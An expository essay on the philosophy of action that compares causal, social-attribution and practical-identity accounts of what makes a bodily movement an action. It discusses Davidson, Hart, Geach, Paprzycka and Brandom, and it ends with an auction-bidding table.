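# What makes a bodily motion an action: social-attribution and practical-identity accounts of agency

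## What separates an action from a movement that merely happens

The philosophy of action studies what it is for someone to do something rather than have something happen to them. Its stock example is a rising arm. When a man's arm goes up at an auction, he may be bidding or his shoulder may have cramped, and the two can look the same from across the room. Here, a *motion* is a bodily movement described without saying whether anyone did it. An *action* is something an agent does, and an agent is a being with the capacity to act. The puzzle is why some motions are actions while others merely happen.

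In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) posed the question in the form most philosophers now know: what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it? He suggests the feelings of movement in the body as one candidate. But he also describes a laboratory subject who, under an electric current and with his eyes shut, reports that he is moving his arm up and down while the arm stays still, so the feeling can occur without the action. A wish can't be what is left over either, since people who raise their arms don't wish that the arms would rise and then watch to see whether they do. Wittgenstein offers a few contrasts instead of an added ingredient. Someone who raises his arm doesn't have to wait for it to go up, as he would wait for a pounding heart to settle, and he isn't surprised when the arm rises.

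It is not clear that Wittgenstein thought anything is left over when we subtract an arm's rising from a person's raising it. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes as common but contested, some risings of an arm are actions and others are not, and a theory of action should name the further factor. A sleeper's arm may rise when she is tickled, for example, without her raising it. In *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (1980), Hornsby asked whether some other condition makes up the difference, since the arm's rising is necessary for raising it but not sufficient. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had already proposed one, a desire or act of will that causes the movement. A number of recent philosophers think the subtraction is a mistake, because an action does not divide into a motion and some simpler additional element.

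### Whether, which and whose

We can ask whether the arm movement at the auction was an action at all, which action it was (a bid, a wave to a friend, a stretch), or whose action it was. Philosophers do not always distinguish these questions, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

The philosopher Donald Davidson gives an example in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) that separates whether a motion is an action from which action it is. A man may spill his coffee on purpose, he may mean to spill what he thinks is tea, or a companion may jiggle his hand. In all three cases he spills the coffee, but in the third the spilling is not his action. In the second he does act, although he is wrong about what he is doing.

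The easy version of the question of whose action a movement is asks which person acted. If someone grabs my arm and lifts it, I am still an agent in that I am the kind of creature that acts, but, as Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), I do not play the agent's role in that movement. The hard version asks whether an action is fully the person's own. Harry Frankfurt observed that people can fail to identify with the desires that move them, and David Velleman concluded that a theory built only from such desires leaves the agent out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents Velleman's argument alongside Alfred Mele's reply that the agent does take part in these cases, only defectively. Mele seems to be right that these are actions, since a smoker who hates her craving and lights up anyway has lit a cigarette. Frankfurt's observation may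 still matter a good deal to whether the action is fully her own.

### The standard answer

For Davidson, an event is someone's action if it is intentional under some description. It is intentional under a description if the person's beliefs and desires make sense of it, so described, and cause it in the right way. One can accept the first claim without the second. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* did as much as anything to found the modern study of action, also explained action through intentional action, but she did not explain intentional action by its causes.

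A well-known example from Davidson illustrates the phrase "under a description." A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted the light on, which explains the flipping but not the alerting of a prowler he knew nothing about. If the flipping and the alerting are one event, then whether it is intentional depends on the description, since it is intentional as a flipping but unintentional as an alerting.

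Whether an event is an action does not vary in this way. If the man did it intentionally under at least one description, the event is his action however anyone describes it. The theory can therefore count mistakes and accidents as actions. A misreading, for example, is an action because it is also a reading, which the reader was trying to get right.

Alvin Goldman counts actions differently from Davidson and would find four at the light switch, though the choice between their counts seems to make little difference to what an action is. Alvarez and Hyman disagree with Davidson more seriously. In *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), they deny that actions are events and hold that some human actions are not intentional under any description.

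The causal part of the theory starts from what Davidson calls a primary reason, which is a pair of attitudes. One is a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The other is a belief that this action, under the description in question, is of that kind. The man at the switch wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it.

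Davidson requires that the pair cause the action, because people often have more reasons than they act on. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Something has to make that true, and on Davidson's view it is that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another explanation of what makes it true. Some appeal to the fact that Larry would have gone had there been no soda, and would have stayed at home had he not needed a haircut. Davidson's supporters will reply that this is so only because of which desire caused him to go.

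An action also gains new descriptions as its consequences unfold, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. For example, a queen moves her hand, emptying a vial of poison into the king's ear and killing him. Davidson insists that she performs no further act of killing after moving her hand, and that the poison then causes his death. "She killed the king" describes her hand movement by mentioning its result.

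The accordion effect, by which we count an agent as having done what his act caused, applies only when there is an intentional act to start from. An officer who presses a button to call for tea, and thereby fires the torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave throws him against the button instead, he has not sunk the ship, even though the torpedo still sinks it.

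A further question is how many of an action's longer descriptions are intentional. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagines a man moving his arm up and down, thereby working a pump, thereby supplying a house with water, thereby poisoning the people who live there. If asked why he is doing the first thing, he may answer with the second, and so on up the series. But he might know about the poison and say that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe says this answer falls outside the range of answers by which she defines intentional action, but she immediately asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. That worry applies to any view on which the agent's own account of herself helps to make her motion an action.

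### The climber

The problem for the causal part lies in the words "in the right way", as Davidson's own example shows. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens.

The climber seems to meet every condition on the list. He has a desire and a belief that together would make sense of letting go, and they cause his hands to open. Yet the movement was closer to a shudder than to an action, because he never chose to let go and didn't do it intentionally under any description.

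Davidson discusses another case, which he took from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Here too the causal chain goes astray, but only after the man has intentionally fired a gun. He has certainly acted, and the doubt is about whether he killed his enemy intentionally. The climber's case is worse for the theory because it raises doubt about whether the climber acted at all, not just about which description of an action makes it intentional.

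Davidson saw that the problem remains even if the belief and the desire must first make the climber want to loosen his hold there and then, because that new want could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it.

Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, not only what comes before it. A related test is whether the movement would have adjusted to different circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, a man letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently, but the unnerved climber would not have. This handles the climber as Davidson describes him, but a causal theorist must still explain the guidance without simply assuming an agent who does the guiding. More recent proposals appeal to the fine-grained control of movement,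 but there is no agreed solution, and Chen (2025) still asks whether such control is enough in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*

Davidson's climber example shows that having the right causes is not enough to make a movement an action. It does not show that causes are irrelevant, and Davidson continued to think they were necessary. Nor does it show that the missing element lies in other people or in the climber's picture of himself. Rival theories have been said to face similar difficulties. But after fifty years of attempts to repair the causal theory, it is at least reasonable to ask whether the missing element is a cause at all.

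### Two other families of answer

Davidson's theory and most of the repairs to it are *capacity accounts*. They hold that a motion is an action because of what the agent can do or what caused the motion, whatever anyone thinks or says about it. In the two families of alternatives, whether a motion is an action depends much more on someone's attitude towards it.

On a *social-attribution account*, a motion is an action because others hold the one who moved responsible for it, or could properly do so. Davidson provides some material for this view when he remarks that to attribute agency is typically to accuse someone or to assign responsibility. Ferrero likewise treats answerability as the default for human conduct, with excuses as the exceptions. Actions like bidding, which need a social setting, also support the view. Wittgenstein imagines cutting one minute of a coronation out of its surroundings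 and putting it where gold is the cheapest of metals and a crown looks like a parody of a hat. The hands move as before, but it is hard to see how they could be crowning anyone. A capacity theorist can accept that such actions depend on their setting, because this concerns which action took place. The social-attribution theorist adds that whether there was any action also depends on how others treat, or may treat, the one who moved. The climber's companions may think worse of him for his wish, but once they know the whole story, they cannot properly treat the loosening of his hands as something he did.

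On a *practical-identity account*, a motion is an action because it comes from a self-conception that the agent endorses. A practical identity is a description under which a person values herself and from which she draws reasons, such as parent, doctor or citizen. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known defender of the view, belongs to a tradition going back to Kant on which agency can be understood only from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Critics complain that its members decline to explain how anyone controls a body in a world of causes. The account is appealing because it addresses the harder question of what makes a movement a person's own. If a person can be moved by desires she disowns, perhaps a movement is fully her doing only when it expresses who she takes herself to be, and perhaps that is what makes it an action. The climber's loosening hands do not express who he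 takes himself to be. The account needs to define "comes from" carefully, though, because a self-conception could presumably unnerve him as thoroughly as a wish could, and loosen his hands in the same way.

### Evidence of action, or what makes it one

Attributions are a good guide to who did what. Davidson calls the accordion effect a mark of agency because one way to find out whether an event was an action is to ask whether we can attribute its effects to a person. He adds that this gives no clue as to what makes the underlying bodily movement an action. He therefore takes the attribution as evidence, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever that would exist without the thermometer. By contrast, when a club elects a treasurer, the vote makes her the treasurer. A social-attribution account needs this second relation, called *constitutive dependence*, because it holds that the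 attribution helps to make the motion an action.

Causal dependence on other people is easy to confuse with constitutive dependence. Perhaps children become agents only because adults treat them as agents from very early on. If so, other people are causally necessary for agency, as food is, and a capacity theorist can accept that.

We can tell the claims apart by holding the motion and its causes fixed and varying the attribution. A woman alone on a mountain path raises her arm to shade her eyes, and nobody ever knows. If attribution is only evidence of action, she still acted, even though that evidence is missing. If her action consisted in someone else actually holding her responsible, she did nothing, which is very hard to believe. A defender of the second claim could count the woman as her own attributor, since she treats the motion as an action. That moves the view towards practical-identity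 accounts, which face the same question of whether her endorsement makes the motion her action or only acknowledges that it already was. The defender could instead appeal to how others *could properly* treat her, whether or not anyone is there.

Suppose everyone at the auction takes the man's cramp for a bid. The hammer falls, and under the house rules he may even owe the money. If a motion is an action because people actually treat it as one, then he bid, and the room cannot have been wrong about it. If it is an action because it is proper to treat it as one, the room can be wrong, which is surely what we want to say. But this second account has to explain what makes the treatment proper. If it was improper to treat him as bidding simply because he didn't raise his arm, and it only went up, then proper attribution depends on a prior fact about whether he acted, and is only evidence of that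 fact after all.

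## Action as something people are held responsible for: Hart and his successors

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the social-attribution account its best-known early statement in a 1949 paper, *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*. In Hart's view, we use sentences like "He did it" mainly to admit liability, accuse people and ascribe responsibility to them, so saying one is more like giving a verdict than reporting what caused a movement. He thought philosophers misunderstood action because they took these sentences to be descriptions and then looked for what they described, such as an act of will or some other mental cause.

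Hart compares actions with property. A father who hands his son a gold watch and says "This is yours" is making the boy its owner, not telling him who owns it. A judge who settles a dispute about ownership does something similar. Hart says the judge's decision can be good or bad, and a higher court can reverse it, but it can't be true or false. Mazuga (2011), in *Ausdruck und Zuschreibung von Handlungen*, takes Hart to mean that actions differ from other events only in what they count as within a community, not in their make-up. Hart calls action "a social concept and logically dependent on accepted rules of conduct".

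Hart allowed that these sentences have other uses. A landowner showing visitors around may point to a field and say "This is mine" purely to inform them. Hart thought that verbs of action also have an important descriptive use, especially in the present and future tenses, and that we use them to ascribe responsibility mainly in the past tense.

### Contracts and hammers

Hart's argument starts from the law of contract, in a passage that Duarte d'Almeida (2016) quotes at length in *Geach and Ascriptivism*. A student of English law learns that a valid contract needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance, sometimes a written memorandum, and "consideration", which is roughly what each side gives in return for the other's promise. But even when all of these are present, there may be no valid contract because, for instance, one party lied to the other or threatened him. So the student also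 has to learn what can follow the word "unless". Hart called such concepts *defeasible*, a term from property law for an interest that certain events would end but that otherwise remains intact. He concluded that we can't define a contract by necessary and sufficient conditions.

Suppose we see Smith strike a woman, and we say "Smith hit her." We might then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to hit him with a hammer, that a bully forced him to do it, or that he is mad. In each case, Hart says, we would withdraw our remark or at least qualify it. But Smith's hand still struck her, and if "Smith hit her" had only described the physical facts, we would have no reason to withdraw it. Hart infers that the remark also ascribed liability to Smith on the basis of those facts.

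Hart anticipated the objection that all these excuses are signs that the same mental element is missing. If they were, that element would belong in the definition of action, and "Smith hit her" would be a description after all. Hart rejected the objection, and his four excuses do seem too varied to share one missing element.

The variety of these excuses is also a problem for Hart. If Smith hit her in self-defence, or because a bully made him do it, he still hit her and meant to. In the case of the nail, he hit her by accident, but nobody thinks that the swing of the hammer merely happened to him. Madness could go either way, depending on the kind. So at least three of the four excuses leave the blow quite unlike a cramp. They cancel or reduce the blame, and perhaps we withdraw only the suggestion of blame that the bare sentence carries. To show that *action* is defeasible, Hart needs cases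 like a spasm, or a stranger shoving Smith's arm, and in those cases it is most tempting to say that some ingredient is missing.

It also seems too quick to infer that a remark wasn't a description just because we withdraw it while still accepting the visible facts.

A visitor who sees a man lying still with his eyes shut may say that he is asleep, then take it back on learning that he is only pretending, even though his eyes are still shut. "He is asleep" was still a description, but it went beyond what the visitor could see. "Smith hit her" might also go beyond the visible facts, by describing Smith's mind or his control over his arm.

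Mazuga, who is sympathetic to Hart, worries about ascriptions that nobody gets to challenge. Smith bumps a woman hard in a crowded underground station without noticing. She takes it for a deliberate blow, silently calls him a brute, and never sees him again. Hart says what would count against her ascription but, as Mazuga points out, he seems to offer nothing that would count in its favour, so it stands as long as nobody contests it. Hart could reply that the ascription is defeated if Smith has a defence, even one he never gets to present. That is a better view, but it makes the woman wrong because of a fact about Smith, namely that he didn't know he had hit her.

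### Geach's objections

The name "ascriptivism" comes from *Ascriptivism* (Geach 1960), a critique of the view that to call an act voluntary or intentional is to hold someone responsible for it, and so to say nothing true or false.

Geach thought that only badly chosen examples could make this view attractive. He found it "absurdly solemn, not to say melodramatic" to talk of imputing or excusing acts such as buttering toast, scratching one's ear or humming. George Pitcher made the same complaint in the same year, noting that one such example, a man's hitting a woman, is a wrongful action, or at least looks like one. Duarte d'Almeida lists more than a dozen other works that make this objection. An ascriptivist can reply that I am responsible for buttering my toast in the looser sense that someone could ask me why I did it, though this sense is far from the one involved in liability and verdicts.

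Pitcher also argued that Hart's account is circular, because it is actions that we hold people responsible for. Hart can reply that we hold them responsible for events, but philosophers still dispute whether responsibility can be more basic than action.

Geach's story of the coconut palm describes blame without action, the reverse of the toast-buttering case. In a community that punishes even involuntary killing with death, a man falls out of a palm tree and breaks a bystander's neck. The dead man's brother demands the culprit's life. The chief orders the culprit to stand under the tree and tells the brother to climb up, fall off and break the culprit's neck. The brother declines. Geach's point is that the brother may still think the man deserves to die, but his reluctance shows that he knows perfectly well the difference between doing such a thing on purpose and having it happen to him,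 even though his moral code attaches no importance to that difference.

This seems to me the most damaging of Geach's objections to any view that explains action by actual blame.

A community can hold a man responsible for a fall even though the fall is something that happened to him, not something he did. An ascriptivist might answer that the brother's demand involves the wrong sort of responsibility, and that the right sort applies only to things people do. But the ascriptivist then needs a way to identify the right sort without already knowing which things people do.

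Geach's most famous objection concerns logic. Hart's account explains what a speaker does by saying "Smith hit her" as a complete remark. The same words also occur inside longer sentences, where nobody is accusing anyone. A magistrate who says "If Smith hit her, he owes her compensation" may have no idea whether Smith hit her, and she has not held him responsible for anything. Yet she can go on to reason like this:

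1. If Smith hit her, then Smith owes her compensation.
2. Smith hit her.
3. Therefore, Smith owes her compensation.

The magistrate's argument is plainly valid, since it is an instance of *modus ponens* ("if p, then q; p; therefore q"). But it is valid only if "Smith hit her" means the same in both premises. The argument "if Jones is at the bank, his feet are wet; Jones is at the bank; therefore his feet are wet" fails if "bank" means the side of a river in the first premise and a place to cash cheques in the second. If "Smith hit her" gets its meaning in line 2 from the act of holding Smith responsible, it can't have that meaning in line 1, where nobody performs such an act. The magistrate's argument would then equivocate in the same way and be invalid.

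Geach's examples used the words "true" and "bad", and he held that the same reasoning applies to "intentional" and "done on purpose". He traced the mistake to confusing two things the logician Gottlob Frege had distinguished, predicating something of a thing and asserting that the thing is so. The magistrate predicates hitting of Smith in line 1 but asserts it only in line 2. We therefore have to explain accusing Smith of hitting her in terms of what it is for him to have hit her, not the reverse. John Searle raised much the same objection at about the same time, and philosophers still discuss a version of it about moral language, called the Frege-Geach problem.

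Geach replaced ascriptivism with the "natural view" that to ascribe an act to someone is to describe its cause. He regarded inner acts of will as a myth, and he thought that when we knowingly give rise to a movement there is only one event, not a mental event followed by a bodily one, so his view differs from the causal account Davidson later gave. He also admitted that he had no adequate account of causality to go with it. So even if all his objections to ascriptivism succeed, we still lack an explanation of why the loosening of the climber's hands was not the climber's action.

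### What Hart took back

Hart accepted the criticism. He left the paper out of his 1968 collection *Punishment and Responsibility*, citing Geach and Pitcher. In an interview twenty years later, he said that the paper contained some useful and true things, but that its central claim, that we ascribe an action to someone instead of describing what he did, was mistaken.

Duarte d'Almeida thinks that Hart was wrong to give in to Geach, though perhaps not wrong to disown the paper. Hart made a claim about speech, that people who say "He did it" are typically ascribing responsibility, and a claim about meaning, that we can't explain "He did it" as we would a description, by giving necessary and sufficient conditions. Geach's logical objection attacks the step from the first claim to the second. But Hart had another reason for the second claim, which was defeasibility. His treatment of contracts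 shows this, because he thinks "contract" resists definition for the same reason that action does, yet never suggests that the word is a device for performing a special speech act. The argument about Smith and the compensation does not address that reason.

This is a convincing reading of Hart's argument, but it saves less than one might hope. Hart treats "this is not a description" and "this has no necessary and sufficient conditions" as the same claim. Duarte d'Almeida notices this and sets it aside, but it matters a good deal here, because a description can use a term that has no necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, "They are playing a game" is a description even if Wittgenstein was right to doubt that all games have something in common.

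It is also unclear whether the list of exceptions can be completed. If it can, we could get a definition by adding "and none of these exceptions applies" to the other conditions. The list for contracts plausibly can't be completed, since courts and legislatures can recognise new defences. It is much less obvious that a ruling could create a new way for an arm to go up without its owner raising it.

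Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, reports that critics have uniformly found defeasibility the most agreeable part of Hart's paper. That may be because accepting it commits them to little. A capacity theorist can agree that we presume people to be doing what their bodies do, and that we drop the presumption when we hear about a cramp. Loui adds that even Hart's link between ascribing acts and responsibility is less mistaken than some have thought. Defending that link, however, requires moving from what speakers do with "He did it" to a claim about actions themselves.

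Andrew Sneddon, one of Hart's successors, calls his view "neo-ascriptivism". He holds that an event is an action only if it is possible to attribute responsibility for it. This view can account for conditional sentences, because "If Smith could properly be blamed for the blow, he owes her compensation" means the same whether or not anyone blames him.

In *Action and Responsibility*, Sneddon argues that most theorists ask how an action is produced when they should ask what gives an event the status of an action. He uses Canadian court cases to argue that the law often relies on public norms where philosophers would expect it to look for private mental causes. Banner, reviewing the book in 2007, found his attack on the usual theories more convincing than his alternative. One reason for doubt is that if responsibility is possible only where someone has acted, every action will satisfy Sneddon's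 necessary condition, even if responsibility contributes nothing to making it an action. He needs the further claim that our practices partly constitute actions, and the condition alone doesn't establish it.

Duarte d'Almeida's survey lists Ralf Stoecker, based on a single 2007 paper, both among those who object to Hart's examples and among those who have tried to rebuild Hart's theory. The two positions are consistent, because one can agree that most actions have nothing to do with blame and still explain action by responsibility, provided that "responsibility" means something broader than liability to blame.

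### What we may reasonably expect of someone

Katarzyna Paprzycka has worked out one such broader notion in detail. Her view, *responsibilism*, adapts Davidson's theory that an event is someone's action if it is intentional under some description. Her dissertation, *Social Anatomy of Action* (1997), replaces "intentional" with a different condition, that under some description it would be *reasonable to expect the event of the agent*.

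Paprzycka means "expect" in the sense of expecting something *of* someone, which is different from predicting it. I expect of my guest that she'll close the door behind her. I may also predict that she'll sneeze, because she has a cold, without expecting it of her. Paprzycka also separates moral expectations from practical ones, which lets her deal with Geach's toast. It would be silly to blame or excuse someone for scratching his ear, but if a doctor asked him to scratch it, the doctor could reasonably expect him to do so, and that is all the theory requires. Nobody has to be there, either, since it would have been reasonable to expect the woman alone on the mountain path to shade her eyes whether or not anybody did expect it.

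Habits, slips and things done for no reason also become easier to handle. In a later paper, *O intencjonalności działań i zaniechań, czyli o społecznej naturze sprawstwa*, Paprzycka (2016) points out that theorists can always insist that there is an intention behind such actions, but only by changing what they mean by "intention". She also observes that much of what people call the social nature of agency, such as the way a setting makes a raised hand a bid, is compatible with the standard theory. She proposes that an analysis of agency should mention other people's expectations as well as the agent's state of mind.

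*Social Anatomy of Action* still has to answer Davidson's question of what makes it true that Larry, who wanted a haircut and a cream soda, went to the barber for the haircut and not the soda, if neither desire caused him to go. The paper treats reasons as criteria of selection, not causes. Roughly, a reason explains an action in the way a standard explains why one candidate was selected and another wasn't. The standard need not be the agent's own, since we sometimes act on what other people want or expect. A causal theorist will ask what makes one of Larry's standards the operative one when both would have selected the same trip, and it is hard to see how to answer without mentioning causes.

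It is generally reasonable to expect a healthy man to raise his arm, but when a cramp sends it up, the movement isn't his action. Paprzycka's theory, like Hart's, has defeating conditions, and a cramp is presumably one of them. These conditions can themselves be defeated. If the man had learned to bring on cramps at will and used one to bid, for instance, we might well expect it of him after all. The theory is also meant to exclude cases like the climber's, and it might do so because nobody could reasonably expect him to let go by losing his nerve. But in all these cases it is tempting to say that the expectation is unreasonable *because* the movement was out of the person's control.

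### Omissions, and the return of capacities

The theory does best with omissions. These are awkward for a causal theory, since there may be no movement for the agent's attitudes to cause. In *When an Action is an Intentional Omission*, Paprzycka proposes that someone intentionally omits to do something when she should do it (for example, because she has a duty or because it is reasonable to expect it of her), is able to do it, doesn't do it, and knows all this. On this account, a boy who stays on the sofa as it gets later has intentionally omitted to go to school, and no additional mental cause was needed to keep him there.

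Randolph Clarke objects that knowing we aren't doing something is not enough to make it an intentional omission, which also requires an intention. Otherwise we would all be intentionally omitting to jump out of the window now, since we know that we aren't jumping and are glad of it. Paprzycka replies that not jumping isn't an omission at all, because nobody had a duty to jump and nobody could reasonably expect it. This is a good reply, and it depends on the expectation. If two people sit equally still, with the same abilities and thoughts, but only one of them was due at school, then only that person has omitted anything.

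Paprzycka uses the same idea to explain a well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe. The chairman of a company approves a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. In Knobe's study, 82% of people agreed that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would *help* the environment instead, 77% denied that he helped it intentionally, though he was just as indifferent. According to Paprzycka, people who say he harmed it intentionally really mean that he knowingly failed in his duty not to harm it, and there was no comparable failure in the other story. If she is right, norms affect what people call intentional. But the chairman approved the programme in both stories, so the experiment doesn't test whether norms make something an action. Moreover, Paprzycka's definition of intentional *action* in this paper is fairly orthodox. It requires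 the agent to have the ability and a suitable intention, and to act because of that intention.

Ability is also an explicit condition on omissions. A runner with a broken leg does not omit to run, because he can't, and it would be wrong to burden him with a duty that involves running. Paprzycka concedes that the notion of ability is unclear and that her account needs a better one. The theory of action seems to need it too. I can't reasonably expect my neighbour to mow my lawn, in the sense that he doesn't owe me the favour, but if he did mow it, that would be an action of his. So the sense of "reasonable" that separates actions from happenings has to be closer to what is in people's power than to what they owe one another. One might pin it down by asking whether a cooperative person, at ease and under no pressure, would do the thing if expected to, but that sounds very much like a test of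 ability.

Paprzycka-Hausman, in *Practical responsibility*, finds a similar pattern in Aristotle. Hart tried to understand action by studying the conditions that interfere with it. Aristotle also discussed such conditions, but he added that in all these cases the principle of the movement is not in the agent. This suggests a positive account of action in terms of where a movement comes from.

A responsibilist can reply that norms help to settle what counts as being able. Paprzycka describes someone who misses the deadline for filing taxes because she is lying on the couch with a novel she can't put down. We don't accept that she was unable to file, but we would if she had had a cardiac arrest halfway through the forms. In some cases between these two, whether she is unable to do something or just not trying hard enough probably does depend on how much effort others may demand of her. It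 is hard to say the same about the man at the auction, because the cramp would have raised his arm no matter how much effort the other bidders were entitled to demand of him.

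## Action as a commitment that others keep track of: Brandom

Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, also explains action by responsibility, but he begins with something the agent takes on herself rather than with blame or with what other people may expect. *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (Brandom 1998) gives a compact version of the theory in his book *Making It Explicit* (1994). Someone who acts has committed herself to doing something, much as someone who makes a claim has committed herself to its being true, and other people keep track of both commitments. Brandom credits the idea to Kant. On his reading of Kant, our judgments and actions differ from the responses of other creatures because we are answerable for them, so others can ask us for our reasons.

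### Keeping score

Brandom explains claims before actions because he thinks we can understand reasoning about what is so without mentioning reasoning about what to do, but not the other way round. To intend to put a ball through a hoop, for example, you have to know what would count as its going through.

Suppose that Vera, in a saleroom before an auction, says that a certain landscape is by Corot. She is now committed to defending the claim if someone challenges it, and to what follows from it, such as that the picture is no later than 1875, when Corot died. She has also given anyone who trusts her a licence to repeat it. If she was guessing, though, she is committed to the claim without being *entitled* to it. Simonelli (2020), in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence*, explains that to be entitled to a move is roughly to be permitted to make it, and to be committed to it is to be obliged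 to make it when prompted and to answer proper challenges.

Commitments and entitlements are *normative statuses* that belong to particular people. Vera may be entitled to a claim when her neighbour, who hasn't looked at the canvas, is not. People take two *normative attitudes* towards these statuses, attributing them to others and acknowledging their own. Brandom's *Week 10 Handout* contrasts this picture with a traditional one that has a single status, truth, and a single basic attitude, taking something to be true.

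Brandom calls keeping track of all this *scorekeeping*. Each person keeps a score for everyone in the conversation, herself included. *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* describes understanding a remark as knowing how it changes the score. There is no official score, and two competent scorekeepers can record the same remark differently, because what follows from a claim depends on what else one believes. Suppose a dealer is convinced that Corot painted this bridge only once and that a museum in Lyon owns the painting. By the dealer's score, Vera has committed herself to the picture's belonging to the museum, though she would be astonished to learn this.

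For Brandom, to acknowledge a commitment to a claim is to have a belief, and to acknowledge a commitment to act is to have an intention. He warns against thinking of a commitment to act as a promise, because it isn't made to anyone in particular and the agent can change her mind whenever she likes, essentially without penalty. But the commitment has consequences while it lasts. If Vera intends to be in the saleroom at noon, she can't also intend to have lunch across town at noon, and the rest of us may infer that she believes the sale is today.

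Brandom uses "shall" and "should" to mark the difference between acknowledging a practical commitment and having one attributed to you. Vera's husband attributes a commitment to her when he says "She should stop bidding", and she acknowledges one when she says "I shall stop". She can also attribute a commitment to herself without acknowledging it in this sense, as when she says "I should stop" and promptly bids again. This is how Brandom explains weakness of will. Competent agents reliably turn only their acknowledgements into movements, and a self-attribution may lack that causal power. Her husband's attribution has no such power unless she acknowledges the commitment herself.

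### From the commitment to the arm

Brandom models action on perception. When someone who has learned the word "red" sees a red tomato, she reliably acknowledges a commitment to the claim that it is red, without inferring it from anything. Action runs in the opposite direction. When someone acknowledges a commitment to raise her arm, the arm reliably goes up. Brandom argues that this second capacity need be no more mysterious than the first.

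Brandom therefore defines an action as a performance that either is itself the acknowledgement of a practical commitment or results from a reliable disposition to respond to such an acknowledgement. The first condition covers cases with no separate earlier intention, such as jumping at the moment one thinks "I shall jump *now*", and the second covers plans that someone makes in advance and then carries out.

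For Brandom, responding reliably to something isn't enough to have a concept of it. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" at red things, and a thermostat turns on the furnace when the room is cold, but neither can tell what follows from something's being red or cold, or what would count against it. Action also requires more than a reliable response. A cat is awake and aware, but it doesn't give or ask for reasons, so its leap onto the auctioneer's desk is not an action in Brandom's sense. Many people will find this hard to accept. Brandom can say that he is explaining the kind of action for which we ask people's reasons, but the cat's leap is surely not like a cramp, and his account leaves it unexplained.

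Brandom allows that people can act intentionally without a reason. He thinks intentions stand to reasons as commitments stand to entitlements, so just as people can make claims without evidence, they can commit themselves to doing things they have no reason to do. He therefore distinguishes acting intentionally from acting *with* reasons, which is being entitled to the commitment, and from acting *for* reasons, which is acknowledging the commitment because of good reasoning. Larry wanted both a haircut and a cream soda, and each desire gave him a reason to visit the barber, but only his reasoning about the haircut led him to commit himself to going. Brandom thus keeps Davidson's point that reasons can be causes, which Paprzycka gave up.

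Brandom disagrees with Davidson about the role of desires in practical reasoning. Take the reasoning "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella." Davidson would say that this leaves out a premise, that I want to stay dry, since the conclusion wouldn't follow for someone who wanted to get wet. Brandom replies that a *contrary* desire would indeed spoil the inference, but that this doesn't show that the desire to stay dry was a hidden premise. Additional facts can also spoil ordinary inferences that don't involve desires. If I strike a dry, well-made match, it will light, but not if there is also a strong electromagnetic field. If the match is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields, it will light, but not if someone has also pumped the oxygen out of the room. Nobody can list all such conditions, and adding "other things being equal" only acknowledges that they exist.

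This resembles Hart's point about the word "unless", but Brandom applies it to reasoning in general, not just to legal or quasi-legal concepts. The point also lets him explain desires in terms of commitments. To attribute to someone a preference for staying dry is to accept a pattern of inferences on her behalf, from the rain to opening an umbrella, standing under an awning, or staying in the car. Obligations that come with a job, like a bank employee's obligation to wear a necktie, license other patterns. If desires had to come first, the basic explanation of why Vera raised her arm would be a psychological state that doesn't depend on anyone's scorekeeping.

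The definition also deals with Davidson's original climber, since he hadn't acknowledged any commitment to let go. A harder case is a climber who does decide to let go and is so unnerved by the decision that his grip loosens, because then acknowledging the commitment causes the very movement he committed himself to. Brandom's best answer is probably that a loss of nerve is not a *reliable* way of carrying out decisions, since it would also have opened the climber's hands if he had decided to cut the rope instead.

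That is a reasonable answer, but whether a disposition is reliable depends on the climber's own makeup, not on how anyone keeps score. Brandom's definition therefore includes a capacity condition. The social part of the theory is the other ingredient, the acknowledgement of a commitment. Brandom holds that commitments have content only within a practice of giving and asking for reasons, and that this practice is essentially social.

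### An arm goes up

Vera is now sitting in the third row. Under the house rules, a hand that goes up after the auctioneer names a price counts as a bid at that price. The auctioneer can see only her arm. A bystander in the next seat can also see whether she winces and whether a friend of hers is standing by the door. The table lists the commitments that Vera acknowledges and those that the auctioneer and the bystander attribute to her.

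| What happened | Vera | The auctioneer | The bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her shoulder cramps | Acknowledges no commitment | She is bidding, and must pay if the hammer falls | She has no commitment to raise her arm, which went up by itself |
| She greets a friend | Acknowledges a commitment to wave | She is bidding, and must pay if the hammer falls | She is waving, though the house may make her pay |
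| She bids | Acknowledges a commitment to bid, and to pay if she wins | She is bidding, and must pay if the hammer falls | She is bidding, and must pay if the hammer falls |
| She bids, then denies it | Acknowledged a commitment to bid when she raised her arm, and now says "I didn't bid" | She bid, and she isn't entitled to her denial | He has noticed her friend by the door and believes her, so he changes "bidding" to "waving" |

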